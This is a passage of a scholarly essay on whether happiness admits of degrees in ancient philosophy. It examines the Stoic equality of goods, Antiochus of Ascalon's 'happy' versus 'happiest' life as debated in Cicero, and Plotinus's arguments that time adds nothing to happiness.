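According to Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics hold that all goods are equal, and that each is as desirable as anything can be and cannot become more or less so. Simplicius, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle in the sixth century AD, gives the technical reason in a passage that Graver (2004) translates in *Stoics on the Differentiation of Character*.

According to Simplicius, the Stoics distinguished conditions that can become tighter or slacker from those that cannot. They called a condition without degrees a *diathesis*, or disposition, and counted virtue as one. Another example was the straightness of a stick, which may not last, since anyone can bend the stick, but which cannot increase while the stick is straight. Skills are the reverse, because a musician does not easily lose her skill but can always become more skilful.

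The Stoics held that virtue, like straightness and unlike musical skill, has no degrees. Graver attributes this to their view of a person's mind as a collection of beliefs, and of virtue as the complete agreement of those beliefs with one another. If a witness makes forty statements and no two of them conflict, her testimony is consistent. Another statement could not make it more consistent, though one that conflicted with the rest would make it inconsistent. If a happy life is one of complete agreement, it cannot become happier either.

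The appeal to consistency is the Stoics' best argument for a limit, because consistency has a maximum. But a set of beliefs can be consistent and false, so virtue must require more than consistency. Graver describes the wise person's beliefs as true, properly justified and mutually reinforcing. Justification and support seem to come in degrees, since a detective with five independent clues has a better case than one with two. The Stoics would have to say that no argument could shake any of the wise person's beliefs, so more support would not make them firmer. This answer makes the limit easier to defend but much harder for anyone to reach.

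In *Stoic Virtue*, Siscoe offers the Stoics some support from modern linguistics, using a distinction between two kinds of adjectives. If two men are both fairly short and someone says "point to the tall one", we point to the taller. But if one cup is half full and another three-quarters full, "point to the empty one" makes no sense, although one is emptier. The threshold for "tall" changes with the situation, whereas "empty", used strictly, applies only at the end of the scale. Siscoe argues that "virtuous" and "honest" work like "empty" and "straight".

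Siscoe offers this as a modern defence, not as what the Stoics had in mind. It shows that they were not misusing the word "virtuous" when they reserved it for perfect people. But a fact about the word cannot show that everything valuable about character has a maximum. For example, a perfectly honest person might still become more imaginative in helping others.

### Virtue that spreads

The Stoics seem to have noticed this. After denying that virtue can increase in degree, Cato adds that it can in a sense be "expanded and widened in scope". He does not explain this, but two examples from other sources suggest what he means.

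Graver gives an account of how sages differ. The Stoics spoke of "specialties", such as a fondness for music, literature, horses or hunting with dogs, and these do have degrees. One sage may know a great deal about music and another about horses. Both hold their beliefs in the same perfect way, and neither needs a specialty to be wise. A sage who took up music would then have more wise things to do without becoming wiser.

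In Letter 74, the Roman Stoic Seneca (c. 4 BC–65 AD) compares virtue to the shape of a circle. A large circle and a small one differ in area but not in shape, and a life of virtue can likewise extend further without becoming more virtuous. Plutarch complains that Chrysippus wrote in his book on Zeus that the virtues increase, but perhaps Chrysippus meant an increase in extent.

But a larger circle does contain more area. Whether a sage who acts well in many parts of life is better off than one who acts well in few depends on whether anything besides the "shape" of a life matters for happiness. The Stoics say nothing else does, because they think happiness consists in agreement with nature, and agreement is a matter of shape. Someone who thinks happiness consists partly in what a person achieves or understands will care about area as well.

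Plutarch found signs that Chrysippus was not entirely comfortable with the equality of goods. In his *Moral Questions*, Chrysippus says that not every good gives the same amount of joy. The Stoics count joy among the sage's proper emotions, so if joy were part of happiness, some happy moments would be happier than others. Chrysippus could answer that joy accompanies happiness but is not part of it. On this view, a sage feels more joy when she saves her child from a fire than when she returns a book on time, although both actions are equally right and she is equally happy in both cases. This answer is consistent, but it gives the feeling of happiness less importance than most people do.

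### Preferred indifferents

If health adds nothing to happiness, a sage may seem to have no reason to see a doctor. Aristo, an early Stoic, did treat everything between virtue and vice as equal in value. Cato rejects this view because it would leave wisdom without a function. A wise person has to choose among these things, and no choice would be better than another if they were all equal.

The Stoics usually held that health, life, strength, wealth and reputation are *preferred indifferents*, which are worth selecting but are not goods and form no part of happiness. Diogenes Laertius explains that "indifferent" has two meanings. It can describe things that give nobody a reason to choose, such as whether the number of hairs on one's head is odd or even. Health does attract us, so it is indifferent only in the sense that people can be happy or unhappy with or without it. Zeno took the word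 for "preferred" from royal courts, where it described high officials but never the king. Preferred things similarly rank just below the good and can never become goods.

Unlike goodness, the value of things such as health and wealth comes in amounts. A sage may reasonably select good health over fair health, and a large income over a small one, if nothing else is at stake. Cato's archer shows how this fits with a happiness that has no degrees. Hitting the target is something for him to select, but his true end, and the good, is to shoot well by doing everything he can to hit it, and a gust of wind cannot spoil that.

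An honest card player is in a similar position. She tries to win, and in the game a large win is better than a small one. But if her ultimate aim is to play honestly, her winnings don't make her more successful at that.

Plutarch is unconvinced. He repeats an old joke that Zeno was like a man whose sour wine could be sold neither as wine nor as vinegar, because Zeno's preferred things could be classed neither as goods nor as indifferent. Chrysippus said that a wise man would turn three somersaults for a talent, a large sum of silver, but also that losing his whole estate would matter to a good man no more than losing a small coin. Plutarch thinks these claims contradict each other, but they are consistent if the somersaults take almost no effort, since it is sensible to pick up something of little value when doing so is easy.

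Plutarch raises a more fundamental objection in *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*, a dialogue about Stoic offences against common sense. He asks why nature should make us want health so strongly if having it does us no good. The comparison with the archer does not answer this, because people usually set up a target for practice or sport, and it would be odd to aim carefully at something if there were no point in hitting it. The Stoics say that health is worth selecting because it accords with our nature. To a critic this sounds like saying that health is good for us but using the word "happiness" for something else.

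Cicero opens the conversation with this suspicion, telling Cato that they agree in substance and differ only in language. Cato replies that the Peripatetics think bodily goods contribute to happiness, while the Stoics think a sage on the rack is as happy as one at dinner. This is a real disagreement about happiness, but it leaves open whether happiness in the Stoic sense includes everything that makes one life better than another for the person who lives it.

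### A moment and a lifetime

Chrysippus concluded that someone who has been happy for an instant is as happy as someone who has been happy for years.

Seneca gives the doctrine a gentler form. In Letter 93, on the death of the philosopher Metronax, he says that a life can be complete in a short time, just as a short man can be a complete man. In Letter 74 he imagines drawing two circles in the dust and immediately wiping one out. The lost circle was just as round as the one that remains. Aristotle would have rejected the comparison, because he thought that even a whole day gives a person only part of happiness. Even someone who accepts it may wonder whether it is better to be happy for longer.

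Plutarch replied by quoting Chrysippus against himself. In Harold Cherniss's translation in *Plutarch's Moralia* (1976), Chrysippus says that if someone were to be wise only for an instant, or only as he died, "it would not behoove him even to stretch out his finger" for wisdom. Plutarch objects that Chrysippus also identified wisdom with happiness. If a moment of happiness equals a lifetime of it, and a lifetime of happiness is worth every effort, then a moment must be worth lifting a finger.

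Plutarch gives the example of Lichas, a servant in Greek myth whom Heracles hurled into the sea. He says that, according to the Stoics, if Lichas became wise in mid-air, he would be as happy as anyone has ever been, and yet his wisdom would be worth nothing to him.

The Stoics' best defence is that choices about how long to live depend on indifferents, not on happiness. Cicero has Cato explain that a person should stay alive if he has, or can expect, mostly things that accord with nature, such as health, and may end his life if he expects mostly the opposite. So a sage may rightly end his life while perfectly happy, and a fool may rightly go on living although he is miserable. Chrysippus held the same view, since Plutarch quotes him as saying that we should measure life by what accords with nature and not by goods and evils.

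The defence works well in some cases. Epicurus could not easily explain why a happy man with a painless but fatal disease should take unpleasant medicine. The Stoics can say that life and health are preferred indifferents, so the man has a reason to take the medicine even though more years would not make him happier. A Stoic can therefore prefer a long life to a short one while thinking both equally happy.

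The remark about the finger is harder to explain. Cherniss's "behoove" translates the Greek verb from which the Stoics took their term for an appropriate act, and they decided which acts are appropriate by considering indifferents such as health, wealth and further life. So Chrysippus may have meant that reaching for a moment's wisdom is not an appropriate act, because it secures none of these. On this reading, he was not denying that the wisdom would be good.

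But then Chrysippus should have said that lasting wisdom is not worth the effort either. By writing "only" for a moment, he implies that a longer wisdom would be worth some effort. If the extra time adds no happiness, its value must lie in the indifferents that come with it, and it would be very strange for a Stoic to pursue wisdom in order to enjoy more years of health. He also cannot justify the effort by saying that a longer life gives the sage more right actions to perform, since more goods do not make a life happier either. Plutarch seems to be right on this point, and Chrysippus apparently could not help thinking that happiness ought to last.

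Plutarch collects other cases in which the Stoics seem to rank indifferents above the good. They said that the philosophers Heraclitus and Pherecydes would have done well to give up their wisdom if this could have cured their diseases, and that Ulysses should drink a potion that would make him a fool rather than keep his wisdom in the body of an animal. If virtue outshines health as the sun outshines a lamp, both choices give up far more than they gain. Plutarch's Stoics stipulate that Ulysses would keep his wisdom as an animal, so they can't easily defend his choice by saying that a donkey's body leaves no room for living wisely.

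### Zeus and Dion

The Stoics held that happiness has no degrees and does not increase with time, so a human sage is as happy as a god. Siscoe quotes Plutarch's report that "Zeus does not exceed Dion in virtue", where Dion is a stock name in Stoic examples, like John Smith. Plutarch also quotes Chrysippus as saying that Zeus may rightly be proud of his life, and that all good people may be equally proud of theirs because Zeus surpasses them in nothing.

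The Stoics held that virtue is a rational nature brought to perfection, and that it is the same in gods and humans. It has no degrees, so Zeus cannot have more of it than Dion. Happiness consists in virtue, so Zeus cannot be happier either. In Letter 73, Seneca accepts that Jupiter is good for longer than any human, but denies that this makes him happier. Jupiter also has much more to give away, but Seneca says that the richer of two good men is not the better one, just as a helmsman does not become more skilful by steering a larger ship.

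Epicurus had also said that a happy human could rival Zeus, but his wise man was still vulnerable to pain. The Stoic sage is more like a god because pain cannot reduce his happiness. The sage's equality with Zeus, however, depends on ignoring the scope of their virtue. Zeus governs the universe, while Dion perhaps governs a household. If scope contributed to happiness, Zeus would be far happier.

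In Letter 74 Seneca also uses the gods to argue that wealth and bodily pleasure are not goods. God has no use for banquets or money, he says, so if these were goods, humans would be better off than god. The argument works only if whatever is good for one being is good for every other. Aristotle would have disagreed, since he thought that humans need friends although god does not. Money could likewise be good for humans, who have to buy food, even if it is not good for a god who never eats. The Stoics' claim that Zeus and Dion are equally happy depends on a similar assumption, that happiness is the same for every rational being whatever its other needs and powers.

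### Drowning near the surface

The Stoics held that happiness has no degrees, and so accepted that unhappiness has none either. Cato says that a man drowning just below the surface can no more breathe than one at the bottom, and that a puppy about to open its eyes is as blind as a newborn. Likewise, a person who has made great progress towards virtue is as miserable as one who has made none. Chrysippus similarly said that a traveller one furlong from Canopus, a city in Egypt, is no more in Canopus than one a hundred furlongs away.

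To conclude that everyone short of wisdom is equally unhappy, the Stoics need the premises that virtue has no degrees, that there is nothing between happiness and misery, and that misery has no degrees. The first premise is not enough on its own. No stick is straighter than a straight one, but some bent sticks are much straighter than others. Similarly, a traveller one furlong from Canopus is not there, but he will arrive sooner than one farther away.

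Those premises are hard to believe. Siscoe quotes the philosopher Lawrence Becker's complaint that they put serial killers and mild-mannered reporters on the same level. Plutarch observes that the Stoics did not live by these premises themselves. They called all foolish people equally wicked, but they trusted some with their money and let them marry their daughters, while refusing even to speak to others. He says that in practice they treated people making progress as swimmers near the harbour rather than as the drowned.

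Siscoe answers Becker by treating "virtuous" like "straight" and "empty". Only someone at the top of the scale is virtuous, but people can be nearer to the top or further from it, so an ordinary reporter can be more virtuous than a killer. If happiness depends on virtue, it seems natural to say that the reporter is also less unhappy than the killer. Yet Plutarch reports that Chrysippus thought no life could be more miserable than a fool's. A modern Stoic could reject Chrysippus's claim, allowing that some people are less unhappy than others, and still hold that happiness itself cannot increase.

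If nobody is happy until the last trace of folly has gone, the final small improvement takes a person from complete misery to complete happiness. Plutarch reports the Stoic view that people who become wise often don't notice it at first. He finds it absurd that someone could escape the greatest evil and reach the greatest good without feeling any difference. The Stoic view also conflicts with the usual ancient assumption that happy people know they are happy.

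On the Stoic view, hardly anyone has ever been happy. An ancient commentator whom Siscoe cites called the virtuous person rarer than the Ethiopian phoenix, a bird that supposedly appeared once in several centuries. According to Plutarch, Chrysippus did not claim that he or any of his teachers or pupils was a sage. If the Stoics are right, almost every life that has gone better than another has done so only by containing more preferred indifferents or by coming closer to a happiness it never reached.

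## Antiochus and his critics: whether the happy can be made happier

In the first century BC, Antiochus of Ascalon agreed with the Stoics that a wise person is always happy, but he thought, unlike them, that health adds to happiness. He held that virtue by itself makes a life happy (in Latin, *vita beata*), but that the happiest life (*vita beatissima*) also requires other goods, such as health. A happy person can therefore become happier by gaining these goods.

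None of Antiochus's books survives. Cicero, who heard him lecture in Athens, gives the fullest account of his view in Book V of *On Ends*, where the Roman politician Marcus Piso defends it and Cicero, speaking as himself, attacks it.

### Happy and happiest

Piso argues that we consist of a mind and a body and naturally care about both, so the goods of both belong to our final aim. In his view, virtue matters so much more than the rest that bodily goods are as hard to see beside it as stars in sunlight. But he thinks the Stoics go too far when they say that bodily goods make no difference at all.

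His test case, as Cicero reports it, compares two Romans. Quintus Metellus held the highest offices, celebrated a triumph, and left behind four successful sons and three married daughters. Regulus died a prisoner of war from hunger and lack of sleep. Suppose both men were perfectly wise. The Stoics have to say they were equally happy. Piso says both were happy, but Metellus more so.

This makes happiness very secure. Regulus's captors can take away his food and sleep but not his virtue, so they can make him less happy but never unhappy. Aristotle had said only that a good man with misfortunes like Priam's would be neither wretched nor blessed. Graver (2016) explains in *Instruments and Impediments* how a reader could get Antiochus's view from this remark by taking "blessed" to mean a higher degree of happiness than "happy".

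She also explains that this reading excludes the view of some Peripatetics, who followed Aristotle in treating external goods as tools that people need to act virtuously. The commentator Aspasius compared these goods to a flute-player's instrument. If this view were right, Regulus could not act virtuously without the tools, and would not have even the lesser happiness. Antiochus therefore has to hold that a wise man can exercise his virtue anywhere, even in a prison cell.

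Antiochus claimed to have found his view in the early Academy. Annas treats it as his own innovation, but Graver thinks it may be older, because Seneca attributes it to Plato's successors Speusippus and Xenocrates and never mentions Antiochus. This is not strong evidence, since Seneca's source may have relied on Antiochus.

Piso excludes friends, children and country from the final aim. He says they are worth wanting for their own sake, but if they were all part of the final aim, nobody could ever attain it. They benefit us through what we do for them, because a man who treats his friends well is acting rightly. Excluding them fits badly with the example of Metellus, whose advantages are mostly children and honours. Comparing a healthy man with a starving one would have illustrated Piso's theory better.

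### Cicero's dilemma

Cicero asks Piso whether pain, poverty and exile are evils. If they are, a wise man can suffer them, and a man overwhelmed by evils is not happy. If they are not, then health and wealth are not goods either, and Metellus gains nothing from having them. So Piso must give up either the claim that the wise are always happy or the claim that some of them are happier than others.

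Theophrastus, who led the Lyceum after Aristotle, counted torture, exile and the loss of children as great evils, and concluded that a man who suffers them cannot be happy. Other philosophers attacked him for this, but Cicero thinks he drew the right conclusion from his premises. Zeno denied that such misfortunes are evils, and called a wise man happy even if he was blind, ill, exiled, childless, destitute and on the rack. Piso, who defends Antiochus's view in Cicero's dialogue, counts them as evils but still holds that the wise man is always happy. Cicero says that no ordinary jury would believe Zeno, but that a jury of scholars would at least find him more consistent than Piso.

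The first half of the dilemma depends on what "happy" means. In *Whether Virtue Alone Be Sufficient for a Happy Life*, the fifth book of his *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero says that the word can only mean having what is good without any evil. He compares it to "innocent", since we do not call a man innocent if he has committed even a small offence. Siscoe similarly distinguishes words like "empty" from words like "tall". If "happy" works like "innocent" and "empty", a single toothache would end a man's happiness, but if it works like "tall", Piso can call both men happy and Metellus happier.

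Cicero also argues that nobody can be happier than happy, because adding to enough happiness would make it too much, and nobody has too much happiness. But a traveller with enough money to get home does not have too much if he finds another coin in his pocket. The argument works only if "enough" means "as much as possible", and Piso denies that it does.

### The greater part and the scales

Piso replies that people name a thing after its greater part. In Cicero's examples, a field of wheat is still a field of wheat if it has a few weeds, and a business that makes enormous profits is still profitable if it suffers a small loss. Marcus Crassus, who supposedly laughed once in his life, was still called "the unsmiling". Likewise, a life that is mostly good is a happy life, even if it contains some evils.

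Cicero accepts that some things are named for their larger part. But he objects that Piso recognises three kinds of goods, those of the mind, the body and fortune, and a man who is ruined and tortured by illness has lost two of them. Such a man should not be called happy, just as a field that is two-thirds weeds should not be called a wheat field. Antiochus answered that the kind of good matters here, not the number. A man with one gold coin and two copper ones is left poorer by losing the gold coin than by losing both copper ones.

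Critolaus, who led the Peripatetics in the second century BC, imagined a pair of scales with the goods of the mind in one pan and all bodily and external goods in the other. He thought the first pan would sink so far that it would take the whole earth and sea to balance it. Piso borrows the image and says that virtue would outweigh both earth and sea.

Suppose virtue is worth 1,000 units of happiness, perfect bodily condition adds 50, and the worst suffering takes away 100. Metellus then has 1,050 and Regulus 900. Both lives are overwhelmingly good, but Metellus's is better. So Piso's position is consistent as long as "happy" describes a life that is mostly good.

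Piso's claim depends on whether virtue weighs as much as he says. His evidence is that no one in his school would say that a wise man should give up virtue forever to be free from pain, or that a pleasant wrong is better than a painful right. But these are judgements about what people ought to do. A witness may be right to keep a secret under torture and still be much less happy than if nobody had asked her for it.

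The scales also do not establish that virtue alone is enough for happiness. According to Sharples, in *The Sufficiency of Virtue for Happiness*, Critolaus defined happiness as a "fullness" made up of all three kinds of goods. On this definition a sick man lacks part of happiness and so may not be happy, however little that part weighs. Piso can use the scales only because he also thinks that a happy life needs to be mostly good rather than full.

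Later in the *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero recommends the argument from the greater part to the Peripatetics. He says that farming is profitable despite occasional bad harvests, so a virtuous person's life may be happy even inside the bronze bull in which the tyrant Phalaris roasted his victims. When his companion points out that this contradicts *On Ends*, Cicero answers that philosophers of his sceptical school live from day to day and say whatever seems probable, so his changes of side do little to settle the dispute.

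### Whether the dispute is about words

In Book IV of *On Ends*, Cicero complains that the Stoics will not say that health is desirable, only that it is to be chosen, yet they value it as much as people who call it good. He repeats a joke of Piso's, who asked how calling wealth "preferred" instead of "good" was supposed to make anyone less greedy, when "preferred" sounds, if anything, more impressive.

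According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antiochus of Ascalon*, Antiochus also argued that the Stoics and the Peripatetics agreed in substance and differed in terminology, in a book he sent to the Stoic Balbus. Carneades, an earlier head of the Academy, had said the two schools had nothing to quarrel about, since the Stoics called "advantages" what the Peripatetics called "goods" and both gave them the same weight. In Cicero's dialogue, Piso points out that even Zeno would choose Metellus's life over Regulus's. Zeno calls Metellus's life "preferable" and Piso calls it "happier", but Piso says he values it no more highly than Zeno does.

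In his other arguments in Book IV, Cicero assumes a real disagreement. He says the ultimate good must include everything worth choosing, so that someone who has attained it wants nothing more. But the Stoic sage has attained the ultimate good and still tries to stay healthy. Cicero concludes that the Stoics have given people two separate aims, one to desire and one to select.

In Letter 92, Seneca answers an objection of this kind by saying that the good is in the choosing and not in the thing chosen, so his decision to dress neatly is a good but his clothes are not. Like Cato's archer, this answer keeps the good within the sage's control, but it does not explain why neat clothes are the right choice if the wearer is no better off in them.

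Cicero also asks his readers to imagine that the art of tending vines grew inside a vine. It would consider itself the best part of the plant, but it would still look after the roots and leaves. He thinks reason should likewise look after the body and not abandon it. He adds that even a creature with no body would want something like health and freedom from pain. Virtue could be the sole good for a pure mind only if that mind had nothing of its own to preserve, and he does not think anyone can consistently imagine such a creature.

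Cicero then corrects Cato's comparison between health and a lamp in sunlight. A man who has enjoyed ten years of life would gain something from another equally enjoyable month, but he would still be happy without it. He thinks bodily goods are like the extra month, small gains that still count.

Carneades was right that the two schools would usually make the same choices, but their disagreement is not only about words, because they differ on whether Regulus should be pitied. Antiochus holds that Regulus's suffering is bad for him, so his friends have a reason to be sorry for him. The Stoics hold that nothing bad has happened to him, so his friends' pity is a mistake.

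### Seneca against small additions

Letter 92 of *Seneca's Epistles* is a long reply to philosophers who say that the supreme good "admits of increase". Seneca admits that even Antipater, a leading Stoic, gave external things a slight influence on happiness. Seneca's first reply, that a spark adds nothing to daylight, repeats Cato's comparison with the lamp.

Seneca's opponents say that a wise man in constant, extreme pain is happy but not completely happy. In one of his better arguments, Seneca replies that they have already accepted the harder claim, that virtue can lift a man out of misery into happiness. Happiness is further from misery than from complete happiness, he argues, so if virtue can take a man that far, it should easily take him the rest of the way.

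But a smaller problem may need a different remedy. A life jacket can save a sailor from drowning, but it cannot dry his clothes. Antiochus can similarly say that virtue prevents misery, while only the end of the pain will remove what is still wrong.

Seneca also argues that if misfortune could reduce the wise man's good, it could take that good away entirely. This does not follow if the damage has a limit. In the example above, the worst suffering takes away 100 units out of 1,000, and Regulus can lose no more than that.

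Other opponents held that a wise man in great misfortune is neither happy nor wretched, just as lukewarm water is neither hot nor cold. Seneca answers that lukewarm water becomes cold if we add enough cold water, whereas these philosophers say that their wise man never becomes wretched, whatever troubles we add. He concludes that whatever stops a man from rolling to the bottom also keeps him at the summit. His criticism of the comparison is fair, but his conclusion is too strong, because something could save the wise man from wretchedness without keeping him happy.

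Seneca's opponents object that some things block even the light of the sun. He replies that the sun shines as brightly as ever behind a cloud, and that virtue is likewise at full strength when misfortune hides it. Graver finds this troubling, because someone whose efforts have no effect and whom nobody can observe seems to be only ready to act rather than acting. Her objection is a problem for Antiochus too, since his position requires that Regulus live virtuously in his cell and not merely have a virtuous character.

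Finally, Seneca falls back on the Stoic doctrine that virtue has no degrees, or "cannot be strained tighter", and concludes that a longer life without pain would not make a wise man happier. Antiochus accepts the doctrine but denies that only virtue contributes to happiness, so the argument gives him no reason to change his mind.

### A threshold and a maximum

The dispute depends on the difference between two kinds of limit. A *threshold* is a level that something must reach for a description to apply to it, while a *maximum* is a level that nothing can exceed. If an examination has a pass mark of 50 and a maximum of 100, a student with 50 and a student with 90 have both passed, and neither has passed more than the other, but the student with 90 has done better.

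Antiochus treats happiness as a threshold, which virtue is enough to reach, and the happiest life as the maximum. For the Stoics, the threshold and the maximum are the same, as in an exam with one question, where anyone who passes gets full marks. Cicero's claim that nobody can be happier than happy is true if the threshold is also the maximum, and false otherwise.

Happiness that can increase may still be complete in the sense that people choose it for its own sake and never for the sake of anything further. Regulus would also like to sleep, but he does not want his happiness as a means to something else. Such happiness may also be self-sufficient in a weak sense, if "lacking in nothing" means lacking nothing that a happy life requires. But it cannot be complete in Diogenes of Babylon's sense, in which a complete thing could not be any better.

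Plato held that if an addition improves something, that thing is not the good. On Antiochus's view, health would improve Regulus's life, so by Plato's rule Regulus's happiness is not the good, and the final aim must be the happiest life. But illness can deprive anyone of the happiest life. Antiochus wanted a happiness that misfortune cannot take away and a final aim that nothing can improve, and he can have both only by giving up the usual Greek assumption that happiness is the final aim. On his view, a wise man in prison is happy but has not attained everything he was aiming at.

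It is also unclear whether the happiest life has a maximum. If only virtue and bodily goods count, it probably does, because a body cannot be more than perfectly healthy. But if Metellus is happier because of his sons' careers, a fifth successful son might have made him happier still, and it is hard to say how many would have been enough.

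## Plotinus and Aquinas: time, eternity and degrees of happiness

Epicurus and the Stoics denied that a longer life is happier, but their surviving arguments for this are brief. Plotinus wrote the only surviving ancient treatise devoted to the question, *Happiness and Extension of Time* (*Ennead* I.5). In its ten short chapters, he answers a series of objections to the view that time adds nothing to happiness.

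Some of these objections probably came from his students. Brisson, in *Plotinus*, a review of a book by Eyjólfur Emilsson, explains that Plotinus developed his ideas in class from commentaries on earlier philosophers, and that his listeners' questions survive in the treatises as objections. Layne (2023), in her translation and commentary, identifies Aristotle as a central target because he thought happiness required a complete life. She also stresses the importance of the schools after Aristotle, which held that people can be happy here and now. Chrysippus, according to Plutarch, even held that momentary happiness equals eternal happiness.

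### The life of intellect

Plotinus defines happiness in the treatise just before this one in the *Enneads*. Zamora Calvo (2020), in *Happiness and Homonymy of Life in Plotinus*, explains that for Plotinus life comes in degrees of clarity, rising from plants to animals to reasoning souls. Each is a dim copy of the life above it. The highest life is that of intellect, which grasps the truth directly, without reasoning, and happiness is this life. Every human being could live it, but only the wise do, and they are self-sufficient because they lack no good.

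Gerson (2012), in *Plotinus on Happiness*, describes becoming happy as a change in what a person takes herself to be. She comes to identify with her intellect and looks on her bodily desires almost as if they belonged to someone else.

### Happiness as a present state

Plotinus begins by asking how happiness could increase with time if it is always something present. Having been happy last year does not count as being happy now, just as having been warm last year does not count as being warm now.

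An objector suggests that we always want to live and be active, and that we become happier each time we satisfy this desire. Plotinus answers that everyone would then be happier tomorrow than today, even if they had become no better, and time would replace virtue as the measure of happiness. The gods would also be happier today than they used to be, but never perfectly happy, because there would always be another day to come. He adds that even when we want something in the future, we want it to be present when it comes.

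The argument about the gods works against the view that a god's condition improves every day. But happiness could accumulate even if the god's condition stayed the same. A runner who keeps a steady pace has run twice as far after two hours as after one, though she is no faster. Similarly, a god could be perfectly happy every day and still have had more happy days by now than a century ago.

In chapter 3 the objector imagines a man who has looked at the same sight for longer than another man. Plotinus replies that he has benefited from the extra time if he has come to see more deeply, but that otherwise he would have gained just as much from a single glance. Aristotle had also said that seeing is complete at every moment, but he did not conclude that seeing for longer was worth nothing more.

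The objector then says the man who has been happy for longer has at least had more pleasure. Plotinus does not count pleasure as part of happiness, unless "pleasure" means the unhindered activity in which happiness consists. In any case, he says, yesterday's pleasure is over. According to BMCR's *Plotinus. Ennead I.5* (2024), a review of Layne's commentary, Plotinus does not condemn pleasure but thinks contemplation brings a serenity superior to it.

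Chapter 5 compares a man who is happy all his life with one who is happy only at the end and another who is happy only at the beginning. The objector finds it incredible that the three could have equal shares of happiness. Plotinus complains that this changes the subject, because he was comparing happy people with one another and the objector is now comparing them with people who are not happy. If one person is better off than another, he says, it is always because of something present.

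This reply gives the objector most of what he needs. Suppose the first two men both live to seventy, and the second becomes happy at sixty. The first man is better off than the second at every moment for sixty years, and they are equal for the last ten. Since the second man is never better off, it is hard to deny that the first had the better life. This reasoning does not extend so easily to men who die at different ages, since a man who no longer exists has no present condition to compare with a living man's.

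### Why long misery seems worse

The objector next argues that long pains and sorrows seem to add up to more misery than short ones, and that if time increases misery, it should increase happiness too.

Cicero had made the same objection to the Epicureans, who could reply that only a person in pain has an unmet need. Plotinus answers instead that time by itself does not increase misery either. In a lingering illness the harm "hardens into a state", and the body keeps getting weaker. A man in the tenth year of such an illness is worse off than in the first only because he is sicker. If his condition had never deteriorated, Plotinus says, his only trouble would be that of the present moment.

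Plotinus is right that we often confuse how long a misfortune lasts with the damage it does. When we pity a man for his ten years in prison, we are usually thinking partly of his ruined health and lost friends. Plotinus also explains why happiness and misery seem to differ. Illness tends to get worse if it continues, whereas he thinks true happiness is an unchanging state, so it does not increase with time.

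But the account has to cover pain that does no lasting damage. Suppose a patient must choose between two treatments, one lasting ten minutes and the other ten hours. Both hurt equally at every moment, both cure her, and neither leaves any trace. Plotinus has to say that she is no worse off at any moment of the longer treatment than during the shorter one. This is true, but she would be foolish not to care which one she has. By his own account of desire, she wants the future to be a good present when it arrives, and the longer treatment contains sixty times as much painful present.

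She may well feel differently once it is over. *Exercises Concerned with Time and the Self*, a Gifford lecture on ancient techniques for managing the emotions, observes that we do not seem to mind past evils in the same way unless we think they make the present or future bad. A patient who wakes up cured may hardly care how long the treatment took. Plotinus describes this attitude well. But she cared a great deal the day before, and Plotinus gives no reason to trust her later judgement over her earlier one.

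At the end of chapter 6, Plotinus concedes that people can become happier by becoming more virtuous, because "a greater happiness is the reward of a higher virtue". He still denies that happiness increases with duration, so a person's happiness depends on the level they have reached and not on how many years they have been happy. The Stoics had denied that happiness increases in either way, because they thought that virtue itself had no degrees.

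The concession is hard to reconcile with the claim, a few lines earlier, that happiness is an unchanging state. Gerson suggests a way to understand the concession. He suspects that people who still have bodies can approach complete identification with intellect but never quite reach it. The ideal would then have no degrees, but people could be nearer to it or further away. On this reading, a long life may indirectly make someone happier by giving her time to become wiser. But someone who became equally wise in one year would be just as happy as someone who took forty.

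### Counting the dead

In chapter 7 the objector points out that we add past time to present time and call the total longer. He asks why we should not do the same with happiness, so that twice the time brings twice the happiness.

Plotinus allows that we can count time that has passed, just as we can count the dead. He thinks it absurd, however, to treat past happiness as if it still existed and outweighed the happiness someone has now. His argument, with the conclusion that he needs about long and short lives, is roughly this:

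1. A person is happy only by being in a certain present state.
2. Past happiness no longer exists.
3. What no longer exists cannot be added to what does.
4. So someone who has been happy for years is not, for that reason, happier now than someone who has just become happy.
5. So a long happy life is no better than a short one.

The first three steps support the fourth, but the fifth does not follow, because it is about lives and the others are about moments. The moments of a life never exist together, so if we could add up only moments that did, it would make no sense to say that any life had gone well as a whole. Yet we can judge a symphony as a whole, even though only a few of its notes sound at a time.

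Plotinus's own example supports the objector. A plague that killed ten thousand people was worse than one that killed a hundred, even though none of the victims exists now. If we may count the dead, we may also count past years of happiness. Counting them does not require us to believe that those years still exist, or that the person is happier today because of them.

According to *The Quest for the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Emilsson's essay "On Happiness and Time" contrasts Aristotle, who asked about whole lives, with later authors, who gave up the requirement of a complete life. On Emilsson's reading, Aristotle calls a living man happy only on condition that his happiness lasts, and so judges more than the man's present state. The contrast may be less sharp in the *Eudemian Ethics*. *Complete Life in the Eudemian Ethics* (Vinje, 2022) argues that happiness in that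 treatise is an activity that is complete at every moment, so a life can become complete before it ends.

Plotinus could reply that happiness does not belong to a life in the sense of a biography. Layne translates *eudaimonia* as "well-being" for this reason, which, according to the BMCR review, distinguishes what Plotinus is describing from Aristotle's "life well-lived". The reply is consistent, but it doesn't answer the objector's question, because whether it would be better to live happily for fifty years or for five is a question about biographies.

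### The life that has no parts

Plotinus has a better argument in the rest of chapter 7, where he turns from the present to eternity. By "eternity" he means a life that is whole all at once, not time that goes on forever. He calls time a "mimic of eternity" that breaks up what eternity holds together. He argues that happiness consists in the best life, which belongs to what exists most fully. That life has no stages, so we cannot measure it by time.

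According to the BMCR review, Layne connects this with another treatise, *On Eternity and Time*, in which Plotinus identifies eternity with the life of the divine Intellect, a life that the happy person shares. If happiness is a life without earlier and later parts, there is nothing to add up, and it makes no sense to ask how much of it someone has had. Unlike the argument about the past, this one does not depend on moving from claims about moments to claims about whole lives.

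Plotinus's account depends on a good deal of metaphysics, and even someone who accepts the metaphysics can ask how an eternal happiness belongs to a person who is born and dies. Gerson explains that for Plotinus our intellects are always contemplating, although we do not notice it, and that becoming aware of this would amount to identifying with it. But a person becomes aware at a particular time. If one woman lives with this awareness for forty years and another for a week, we can again ask whether the first has had something more.

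Plotinus has an answer here that Epicurus could not give, because Epicurus held that death ends all sensation. Gerson says that blessedness for Plotinus is real immortality, so a wise woman who dies after a week does not lose the intellect with which she has learned to identify herself. If Plotinus is right about immortality, an early death need not deprive her of happiness, but otherwise his argument does not remove the advantage of a longer life.

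### Memory and good deeds

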